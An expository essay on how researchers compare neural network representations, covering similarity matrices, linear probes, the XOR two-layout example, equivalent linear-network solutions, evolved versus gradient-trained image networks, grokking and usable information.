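# Comparing the quality of neural network representations: the information they encode and how they arrange it

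## What a representation is and what could make one better than another

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, one for each unit (or neuron) in the layer. Together they form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer.

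Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs. It usually sets no target for the vectors computed between input and output, so two networks can hold the same information in different arrangements, and can give the same answers while differing inside. Researchers compare representations to find out how networks change during training, how extra width or depth affects them, or whether a small network has acquired what a large one learned. Some also want to know which of two representations is better, but the field has no agreed answer to that question.

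### From activations to a matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer. The representation at a chosen layer is a matrix R, formed by running N inputs through the network up to that layer and stacking the resulting vectors as rows. R has N rows and D columns, where D is the number of units in the layer. Row i holds the layer's output for input i, and column j holds unit j's activations across all inputs. For 1,000 photographs and a layer of 512 units, R is a 1,000 by 512 table of numbers. Each row is also a point in a D-dimensional space, called the embedding space, so the whole matrix is a cloud of N points.

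The similarity matrix is a different table, with N rows and N columns, that drops the coordinates and keeps only the relations between points. The entry for inputs i and j is either the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) or the distance between them. Rotating the whole cloud about the origin changes the coordinates in R but not the similarity matrix. The matrix therefore does not show which unit did what, which is a drawback if individual units matter, but it makes networks of different widths comparable. For example, a layer of 512 units and one of 2,048, run on the same 1,000 photographs, both give a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

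A reader is anything that takes a representation as input, such as the next layer, another network, or a probe, which is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property. The simplest reader is a linear readout. It computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·x + c, and outputs yes if the result is positive and no if it is negative. In two dimensions, the points where w·x + c equals zero form a straight line that separates the yes outputs from the no outputs. In more dimensions, they form a flat surface. Researchers usually train such a readout on frozen features, meaning that they keep the network's own weights fixed and adjust only w and c. If the readout succeeds, the representation must already have encoded the property in a form that a line or flat surface could separate.

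*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) applied this procedure to "digital twins" of the mouse visual cortex, which are networks that predict the activity of real neurons. It froze networks of eight architectures and trained linear readouts for orientation, changing contrast and the direction of moving dots. Every architecture gave usable results for orientation and contrast, though some did much better than others. Results for motion were closer to chance. Architectures that predicted neurons better also tended to give better readouts, but eight architectures are a small sample for a trend, and some that predicted neurons about equally well still differed in what a linear readout could extract.

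### Similarity and quality

How similar two representations are is one question, and which of them is better is another.

Measuring similarity doesn't require a purpose, but it does require deciding which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues call two representations equivalent if some transformation from a stated set turns one matrix into the other. The set usually includes reordering the units, because their numbering is arbitrary, and often includes rotation. Their counterexample for rotation is a word embedding with interpretable axes, such as one running from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the embedding would make its axes uninterpretable, so a measure should detect the change. The changes a measure ignores by design are its invariances. Representational similarity is the degree to which two representations agree in content or arrangement once the invariances are set.

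The quality of a representation can be judged only relative to a purpose. If two networks both discard colour, their representations may be nearly identical, yet both are useless for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. If both keep colour, but one encodes it in a single unit and the other spreads it over a hundred, a linear readout may do equally well on either, even where a unit-by-unit comparison finds little in common. Resemblance to a representation of proven quality is good evidence only when the differences that the similarity measure ignores do not affect the readout either. Functional similarity, the degree to which two representations support the same outputs on a stated task, does not establish quality, since two networks can agree on the same wrong answers.

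Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, asked what makes one representation better than another. One of their answers was that a good representation is a useful input for a later predictor. They also proposed that it should disentangle the factors behind the data, so that, for example, an object's shape and the light falling on it vary separately in the vector. Finally, they proposed that it should discard as little information as practical, because one seldom knows in advance which details a later task will need.

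Under the information bottleneck principle, which Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Use and usability*, the best representation for a task instead holds everything relevant to the task and nothing else. A representation that keeps information about the lighting is then worse for naming objects, though Bengio and colleagues would probably consider it better. The two standards differ over how many tasks the representation has to serve, so no measurement inside the network will resolve the disagreement. Fourteen years after the review by Bengio and colleagues, Baker and colleagues still describe the question of what makes one representation better than another as an active area of research.

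### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker and colleagues break the loose idea of a useful representation into four aspects. An internal state carries information if it depends statistically on something in the world. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. The information is in a usable format if later parts of the system could process it. The system uses the state if the state has a causal effect on behaviour or on another internal process.

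Any of these can be present without the others. A rat's brain may clearly register the texture of a maze's walls, but that texture is irrelevant while the rat is looking for food. It becomes relevant when the rat looks for a place to climb out. The signal leaving the retina, by contrast, contains useful information, the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout cannot extract it. *Do rats see like we see?* (Rust, 2017) explains why. The photoreceptors deliver something like a grid of pixels, and one object produces very different pixel patterns as distance, angle and lighting change, while different objects can produce similar ones. The brain has to reorganise the signal before identity becomes easy to read.

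That reorganisation cannot increase information content, meaning what a reader of unlimited power could recover about the object, because processing a signal can at best preserve the information already in it. But usable information can rise from one stage to the next. This is the amount by which a representation reduces prediction loss for a reader from a stated, limited family.

How usable a representation is depends on what reads it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for someone with the key and the means to use it. Researchers commonly use linear readability as a stand-in for usability, reasoning that a linear readout roughly matches what the next layer or brain area can do in one step. Baker and colleagues object that a linear readout may be too weak, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions,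 and that it may also be too strong if it draws on every unit at once, because real neurons have sparse connections.

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information it encodes, because the researcher adds the probe from outside. If the probe succeeds, the information was available, but the network may have ignored it. Showing use requires intervening on the representation. For example, many parts of a monkey's nervous system may carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but part of the evidence that the monkey uses activity in one visual area, MT, to judge the direction is that interventions there change its decisions.

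### Two signs and two layouts

Two representations can contain the same information but arrange it differently. For example, let a and b be two independent signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Layout A stores the pair (a, b). Layout B stores (a, ab), where the product ab is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ.

| a | b | Point in layout A | Point in layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
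| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

Replacing the second coordinate with the product of the two coordinates converts either layout into the other. The new second coordinate is ab when starting from A, and a·ab = a²b = b when starting from B, because a² is always 1. Both layouts hold the same two bits and put the four inputs on the corners of the same square. The only difference is that the two inputs with a = −1 have swapped corners.

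In layout A, a linear reader can read b from the sign of the second coordinate, using a horizontal line through the middle of the square. To read ab, it would need a line with (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) on one side and the other two corners on the other. Suppose such a line existed, so that w₁a + w₂b + c was positive at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Adding the two positive values cancels the w terms and leaves 2c, so c must be positive. Adding the two negative values also leaves 2c, so c must be negative. These contradict each other, so no such line exists. This is the exclusive-or, or XOR, problem, and *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Minsky and Papert with the observation. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly. If a linear reader has to predict ab as a number, under squared error,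 its best prediction is always 0, because ab is uncorrelated with a and with b.

In layout B the second coordinate is ab, so the horizontal line separates the points by ab, and no line can now separate them by b. Layout A is therefore better for reading b, and layout B is better for reading ab. The two layouts tie on a, and they tie on everything for a reader that can multiply. Which layout is better depends on both the property and the reader.

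The layouts also differ in how well a linear readout trained on only some of the inputs works on the rest. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes layout A's square with coloured shapes at its corners, where a linear decoder that learns to tell the shapes apart on red examples also works on blue ones without further training. Similarly, a linear readout that learns b in layout A from inputs with a = +1 still works when a = −1. In layout B, the same training would produce a readout that uses the second coordinate, which equals b only when a = +1, so every answer would be wrong when a = −1.

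A representation could store all three numbers, (a, b, ab), and make each of them readable. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes this step geometrically, as a twist that lifts a flat square into a third dimension. This requires an extra dimension, and even then some properties may be easier to read than others. In a toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), a linear readout could recover both a single input and the XOR of two inputs, but the XOR took weights as large as 13.3, compared with 4 for the single input. Training procedures commonly penalise large weights, so a readout that could use either is likely to use the single input.

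A brain can move between arrangements like these as it learns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 376 neurons in two macaques learning when to expect a reward. The reward followed a blue square or a green diamond, but never a blue diamond or a green square, so colour corresponds to a, shape to b, and reward, which is the XOR of colour and shape, to ab. Early in learning, linear decoders could recover all three, as they can from (a, b, ab). By the last of four learning stages, colour and shape had become harder to decode, while decoding of the XOR had not changed significantly. This final state is closer to storing ab alone than to layout B, which also keeps a.

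Such narrowing can help. In Wójcik and colleagues' models, a population tuned only to the XOR needed fewer units for a stable readout and withstood noise better, but it would be at a disadvantage on a new task that depended on colour. Because the decoders were linear, the fall in colour and shape decoding could mean either that information was lost or that its format changed so that a linear decoder could no longer read it as well.

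### Why there is no answer key

A network's output can often be checked against a right answer. A person can look at a photograph of a dog and supply the label "dog", but nobody can supply the 512 numbers that a middle layer ought to produce for that photograph, or for a sentence. Representations therefore lack ground truth, an independently known correct answer. Bengio and colleagues noted that this makes it harder to choose a training objective. A classifier has an obvious one, to make fewer mistakes, while the objective for a representation is far removed from the task it will eventually serve. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a corresponding point about analysis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which is that benchmarks compare outputs with an ideal, but researchers often study the internals without one.

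The correct output does not determine the internal vector either. Shuffling a layer's units, and the next layer's weights to match, changes the internal vectors but not the function the network computes. A network that must output b can use layout A, or it can use layout B if a later layer does the multiplying.

The real factors behind the data are a and b, but a and ab are also two independent fair signs. Each of their four combinations turns up a quarter of the time, just as with a and b, so someone who saw only these frequencies could not tell which pair generated the data. The advice to disentangle the underlying factors supports layout A only if you already know what the factors are. Kumar and colleagues propose another ideal, in which a network represents each concept once and keeps independent capabilities apart. They call it aspirational, and applying it also takes outside knowledge,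 in this case about what counts as one concept. Researchers who want to check a measure therefore use substitutes for ground truth, such as small networks they built themselves, whose contents they know.

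## Networks that behave alike and represent differently

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, in a network simple enough to solve exactly, one function is compatible with almost any matrix of similarities between hidden vectors. Networks with the same outputs can therefore differ by more than a shuffle of their units or a rotation, since neither changes the similarity matrix.

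### One function, several hidden layers

Their network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. A weight matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, which is the representation, and a second matrix W₂ turns h into the output, W₂W₁x. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, so a single matrix could compute the same function, and the hidden layer adds only a representation to study.

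Take any invertible matrix Q with one row and one column per hidden unit. Replace W₁ with QW₁, and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The second layer now undoes what Q did in the first:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The outputs stay the same for every input, but the hidden vectors change from h to Qh, and the inner product for inputs i and j changes from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. The two inner products are equal for every pair of vectors only if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which means Q is a rotation or a reflection. A Q that stretches or shears the space can change the similarity matrix.

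For example, suppose a network must return its input unchanged, and the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Such inputs are called one-hot because one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Here are three networks that do the task perfectly, with each matrix written row by row.

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden vectors | Similarity matrix | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 4 |
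| Stretched | (10, 0), (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0), (0, 10) | (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) | (100, 0), (0, 0.01) | 200.02 |
| Sheared | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 2) | 6 |

In the identity network, the two inputs have equally long hidden vectors at right angles. In the stretched network, one vector is a hundred times longer than the other. In the sheared network, the vectors are only 45 degrees apart, so the inputs look related in the similarity matrix, although nothing in the task relates them. All three hidden layers hold the same information, and a linear readout with unlimited precision could recover it from any of them. With noise, the second input would be hard to recover from the stretched network, where its hidden vector has a length of only 0.1.

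### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues described all the weight settings that reach the lowest possible training error, assuming that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. They defined a general class of these settings and three special classes within it, each of which also minimises another quantity. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs, and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

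| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Squared norm of W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Squared norm of W₁X plus that of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Squared norm of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Yes |

A general linear solution may respond in any way to input directions that never occur in the training data, whereas a least-squares solution ignores them. Both types of solution barely constrain how the hidden layer represents the training data. Braun and colleagues call the similarity matrices of these representations task-agnostic because they depend on the network's particular weights.

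The two minimum-norm classes remove this freedom by penalizing both layers at once. Stretching a hidden direction by a factor k makes the first layer's entries larger and the second layer's smaller. In the example with two inputs, suppose W₁ is diag(k, 1/k), the diagonal matrix with entries k and 1/k, and W₂ is its inverse. The squared entries of both matrices then sum to 2(k² + 1/k²), which has its minimum of 4 at k = 1 and reaches 200.02 at k = 10. The only changes still possible at the minimum are rotations and reflections, which do not affect the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call such a matrix task-specific.

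In Braun and colleagues' main illustration, each item has a random input vector, and the network must output the item's place in a hierarchy. For minimum representation-norm solutions, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden vectors. For minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities between hidden vectors reflected both the hierarchy and chance similarities among the input vectors. So even two task-specific networks that compute the same function can have different representations, unless the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance. Braun and colleagues also picked a task-agnostic solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant, and its outputs were still correct.

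This matters for anyone who infers that networks compute the same function because their representations are similar. Braun and colleagues let networks wander at random among equally good solutions. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices held steady when both networks were task-specific, but fluctuated unpredictably when at least one was task-agnostic, whether or not they computed the same function. How well one hidden layer could predict another by linear regression also depended more on the class of solution than on whether the functions matched. A linear decoder fitted to a network's initial representation soon failed as the network wandered, although the network's outputs had not changed.

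### What noise and test error select

Since the task constrains the hidden layer so little, something else must explain why trained networks often have representations that reflect their task. Better performance on new data cannot explain this in this setting. The output for a new input is still W₂W₁x, so substituting Q changes the representation but not the test error. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include task-agnostic ones.

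Requiring robustness to noisy inputs does not determine the hidden representation either. Random noise of variance σ² in each input coordinate adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, where ‖·‖² is the squared norm. This term again depends only on the product of the two matrices. It favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers can still take almost any arrangement.

Noise in the weights is different. If the random matrices N₁ and N₂ disturb the two layers, the output becomes

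(W₂ + N₂)(W₁ + N₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂N₁x + N₂W₁x + N₂N₁x

W₂ amplifies the noise from the first layer, and the hidden vector W₁x amplifies the noise in the second, so the split between the layers now matters. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over P training inputs is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where c is the same for all solutions. The two norms in this formula are exactly what a minimum representation-norm solution minimises, so solutions of that class, and no others, withstand weight noise best. For the two one-hot inputs, their sum rises from 4 in the identity network to about 200 in the stretched one, which makes this part of the loss fifty times larger.

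Robustness to damaged weights is therefore some evidence that a network's hidden layer reflects the task, but a low test error is not. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for such robustness, or training methods that favour small weights, could help explain why separate networks and brains often arrive at similar representations. They present this as a bias in some systems rather than a law.

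### Handwritten digits and elephants

Most networks are nonlinear, and substituting Q generally does not work in them because a nonlinear function stands between Q and its inverse. Braun and colleagues studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Several changes to the weights and units of these networks leave their function exactly the same. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units whose outgoing weights are zero. Such changes were enough to give a network a task-agnostic similarity matrix.

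Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network started from small weights, and after training its similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. They then altered the network so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The optimisation had to preserve the predicted digit for every training image, but not the exact output values or the predictions on new images. The altered network therefore matches the original in a weaker sense than the exact changes guarantee.

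The noise results carried over reasonably well. The exact changes did not raise test error across networks from eight random starts when there was almost no noise. Noise in the weights made networks with rescaled, copied or idle units deteriorate faster than the originals, though copying helped somewhat by averaging out the noise.

The theory fully describes the solutions only for two-layer linear networks at their lowest training error, and nobody has an equivalent for nonlinear networks in general. It also doesn't cover how a network reaches a solution. Elephant-shaped solutions exist, but finding one took a deliberate search, and the ordinary training before that search had produced a task-specific arrangement. The results rule out inferring the representation from the outputs alone, but they don't establish how often that inference would be wrong after ordinary training.

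### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared networks that arrived at the same behaviour in very different ways. Each network draws a picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour, so the complete picture records the network's output for every pixel. Similarly, colouring each pixel by a hidden neuron's activation there shows everything that neuron does.

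One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm then varied the parents' networks to make the next generation. Visitors could follow whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They then trained another network of that form from random weights by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. It learned to draw effectively the same skull.

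The two networks had little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the activation images were irregular and patchy, full of fine detail unrelated to a skull, and left-right symmetry appeared only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in separate places, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce the fractured and entangled kind, possibly in large models too.

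Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, some weights had recognisable effects, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye, and the result generally still looked like a skull. In an evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the gradient-trained skull distorted it without any recognisable pattern. They printed a selection of these sweeps and released the full set.

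Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gradient-trained network was just as orderly in a different set of axes, a possibility raised by Braun and colleagues' results. Redrawing its activations along their principal components, the directions of greatest variation, made them look only slightly more organised. Kumar and colleagues also varied weights along random directions, which is equivalent to varying a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the gradient-trained network's skull still fell apart. Networks made only of ReLUs showed the same disorder, so the unusual mix of activation functions in the evolved networks was not the cause. These checks make a hidden rotation unlikely, though they do not cover every possible change of axes.

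The comparison shows that very differently organised networks can produce the same picture, but it gives less evidence about why they differ. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures whose mutated descendants looked good, so the process plausibly favoured networks in which a small change of weights gives a sensible picture. Gradient descent only had to match one picture, and its objective did not reward sensible variations. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Picbreeder's open-ended search, in which the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them resembled a skull. They also cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when given a fixed target picture and no human guidance.

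Applying this finding to large models requires much more extrapolation. A language model is trained on countless examples of many regularities, while the skull network was trained on one skull, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would unify a representation or only add more separate pieces. Some of their evidence is behavioural. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4, its successor, did not make this mistake. That might mean that its arithmetic had become unified, or that separate pieces now covered more cases.

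The skull shows that outputs alone cannot be used to tell which of these explanations is right. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internals. One found many narrow rules about particular squares in a network trained on the board game Othello, which is more direct evidence of patchwork. But these studies have no second network with the same behaviour and a better internal organisation, the comparison that made the skull so informative.

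### Tests of the hypothesis

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, asked whether gradient descent can ever find the orderly kind of network. To score a network from its weight sweeps, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images, whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of nonzero weights for which the model answered yes.

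Keeping the evolved network's wiring but retraining most of its weights from scratch made some neurons symmetric, but the network never recovered its original organisation. A pruning method worked better. It starts with a dense network, repeatedly removes one of each pair of neurons with nearly identical activations, and retrains the rest. In one case, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. The method scored above zero on all three test pictures, while three standard pruning methods with the same number of weights scored zero on all of them. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

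Gradient descent can produce partly organised networks, at least in this small domain, but only with the right depth and connections. Training one network on three different pictures destroyed the organisation, which casts some doubt on the idea that more data will fix the problem, although three different pictures have far less in common than three skulls would. The score also rates a weight that barely affects the picture as highly as one that opens the skull's mouth, so it measures robustness to weight changes as well as meaningful structure. Braun and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect robustness and meaningful structure to occur together, but only for linear networks.

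In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce orderly representations by changing the training objective. They added an autoencoder, a network that here compresses the main network's activations through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct them. They used the reconstruction error as an additional penalty on the main network. The idea is that regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones. To stop the autoencoder from adapting to the disorder, they updated it only on the activations it already reconstructed best.

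On Picbreeder's butterfly, successful runs had more symmetric neurons than ordinary gradient descent produced. The method worked better from some random starts than others, and the two networks that Sheppard and colleagues present drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The judgement that the representations were better also relied on visual inspection. Still, the result weakens any suggestion that gradient descent cannot find such representations, and the original paper had already allowed that carefully chosen regularisation might help.

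In a theoretical reply, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. Thomas argues that training on prediction error lets a network change its internal coordinates and compensate elsewhere, much as Q⁻¹ compensates for Q. Fractured representations therefore persist, on this account, because the data do not rule them out, and a remedy has to constrain how the internal parts respond to interventions. Thomas offers a mathematical framework for doing this but no experiments.

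### When networks unify what they learn

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosopher's account of why patchwork should be common and when it should give way. A student could pass an arithmetic test by memorising sums, but having memorised 7 + 5 = 12, she would still not know 8 + 5. A student who knows the general procedure can work out both. Freeborn argues that deep networks usually resemble the first student, for three reasons. They have enough capacity to fit different parts of the data separately. Training makes small adjustments, which tend to produce local fits before a general rule. And once a patchwork predicts the training data well, the training objective puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.

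Unification, on this account, generally requires a sustained pressure towards simplicity and a simple regularity in the data that the network can represent. Freeborn's main case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3. In the experiments Freeborn discusses, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained on some of the possible sums. It soon got those right but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply, a change known as grokking. Analysis of its internals found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations and add them by combining the rotations, so one procedure now handled every pair. The pressure towards simplicity came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

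Large language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, without any pressure specific to arithmetic. Freeborn cites evidence that they acquire a collection of narrow heuristics instead. This fits the argument, but the two cases also differ in architecture size, training data and the way numbers enter the network, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the conditions. Freeborn suggests that the form of the input may be a third condition.

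Sheppard and colleagues' experiments provide a better test, though that was not their purpose. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the most effective version of their autoencoder penalty cut this to 8,000 steps, about a twelfth as many, though the autoencoder needs extra computation. This supports the idea that pressure towards simplicity speeds up unification. Part of the benefit may come from compression alone, since in another version an autoencoder with fixed random weights reduced the median to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 when the autoencoder learned.

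Freeborn also makes a stronger claim, that without weight decay a network stays in the memorising phase indefinitely. The same experiments count against it. Sheppard and colleagues trained eight transformers with neither weight decay nor the autoencoder, and all eight eventually generalised, after a median of 1.255 million steps. Patchwork therefore lasted a long time in this task, but not permanently. Ordinary training may weakly favour simpler solutions even without an added penalty, a possibility that Braun and colleagues also raise. Freeborn's overall thesis is still consistent with these results because Freeborn describes it as a tendency.

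A fractured representation can still have value. Freeborn's longer companion paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), acknowledges that networks can acquire real but partial understanding, tracking genuine regularities over part of a domain and failing elsewhere. It adds that human understanding is often much the same.

### Correct computation on unreadable codes

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption as the extreme case of how unreadable a representation can be while the computation stays correct. Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it first.

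In a toy version for addition, numbers wrap around at 100, so 118 becomes 18. Suppose you want somebody to add 20 and 30 without learning either number. You add a secret random number to each, 57 to the 20 and 88 to the 30, which gives 77 and 18. The other person adds these and returns 95. You subtract your two secrets, which sum to 45 after wrapping, and get 50. The answer is correct, yet nobody without the secrets can learn anything about 20 or 30 from the codes 77 and 18.

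Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Every step produces a new encrypted representation, which decrypts to the representation the ordinary calculation would have had at that step. The encrypted representations contain all the information, and the system uses it correctly, but a linear readout would recover none of it. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from this failure that the system did not represent the numbers. Lampinen and colleagues similarly conclude that a system can combine parts systematically even when its codes show no visible parts.

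Nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces encrypted networks. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues take this as a hint that the need to compute efficiently pushes real systems towards simpler codes. Such constraints might explain why different networks often end up with similar representations. They also raise the possibility that the similarity comes mostly from easy features that dominate every network's activations. The encryption example is best read as a proof that correct computation doesn't require readable codes, and it gives little evidence of how common unreadable codes are.

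### When outputs are enough

Kumar and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves, that if the skull looks right, it shouldn't matter how the network draws it. For a fixed network on a fixed set of inputs, it may not matter. Someone who only wants that picture of a skull has no reason to prefer the evolved network. The same goes for a classifier that will only process inputs like those its owner has tested it on, as long as nobody changes its weights or uses its hidden layer for anything else.

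Outputs can also expose some of the failures that people blame on bad representations. The transformer that had memorised its sums failed on sums it hadn't seen, and questions about chickens revealed GPT-3's trouble with them. In such cases the networks only seem to behave alike on the inputs tested so far, and testing more inputs is a more direct remedy than inspecting the hidden layer. But no test covers every input, and a patchwork may fail on the ones nobody has tried.

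A network's representation matters separately from its outputs when someone wants to change the network or reuse part of it. Two hidden layers that support the same outputs can respond very differently to noise in the weights, as the identity and stretched networks do. Equally accurate models can also differ in how well their representations transfer to new tasks. Stitching feeds one network's hidden layer into another's later layers, so the result depends on how well those layers can use it. The evolved network is better for someone who wants to open the skull's jaw by adjusting a weight, even though the two networks' pictures match.

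## Measuring the information a representation holds

Because a network's outputs don't determine its hidden layers, researchers have to measure the layers themselves. One measure is how much a layer's vectors reveal about something of interest, such as the object in a photograph or a word's part of speech. Information theory defines this quantity exactly, but the definition assumes unlimited ability to extract the information, so it gives the same score to representations that differ greatly in how easy they are to use. Most practical measures limit how the information can be extracted.

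### Total information

The entropy of a variable Y is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it, measured here in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

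I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The mutual information between a representation Z and a target Y is the amount of information Z holds about Y. In the example of the two signs, ab is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Layout A, which stores (a, b), and layout B, which stores (a, ab), both determine ab completely, so each holds 1 bit of information about it.

The data processing inequality limits what a network can do to this quantity. If a layer computes Z from an input X and has no other access to Y, then

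I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A representation Z computed from an input X cannot hold more information about a label Y than X does, because anyone who has X could carry out the same computation. Information about the label can therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it cannot rise. As Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, mutual information always rates the raw data at least as highly as the best representation of it. It therefore cannot show that a later layer is better, even if the objects in photographs are far easier to name from that layer than from the pixels.

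Scrambling a representation Z with an invertible function t leaves its total information unchanged, because the inequality applies both from Z to t(Z) and from t(Z) back to Z. This is true of the step from layout A to layout B, and also of encryption if the reader has unlimited computing power. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image. She at first reaches to the wrong side for things, although her visual system carries as much information about their locations as before.

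Mutual information is also hard to estimate when vectors have hundreds of coordinates. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for 1,024 examples. The variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

### Usable information

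Xu and colleagues replaced the unlimited reader with a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes a representation z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every possible answer y. A predictor can also work without a representation, written ∅, in which case it can only learn how common each answer is. Two quantities describe how well the family can do:

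H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[z](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

Here E is the average over the data, and inf is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or approach. The expression inside the average is the log loss. It is 0 for a predictor that gives the right answer a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and very large for a confident mistake. Usable information is the reduction in loss that the representation makes possible:

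I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For a certain family of linear predictors, it is the variance that a linear regression explains, not divided by the total variance. Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V be able to ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative.

Suppose a logistic reader predicts ab from two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. It computes a score s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c and assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to ab = +1. The margin m is s when ab is +1 and −s when ab is −1, so a large margin means a confident correct prediction. The loss on each input is log₂(1 + e^(−m)).

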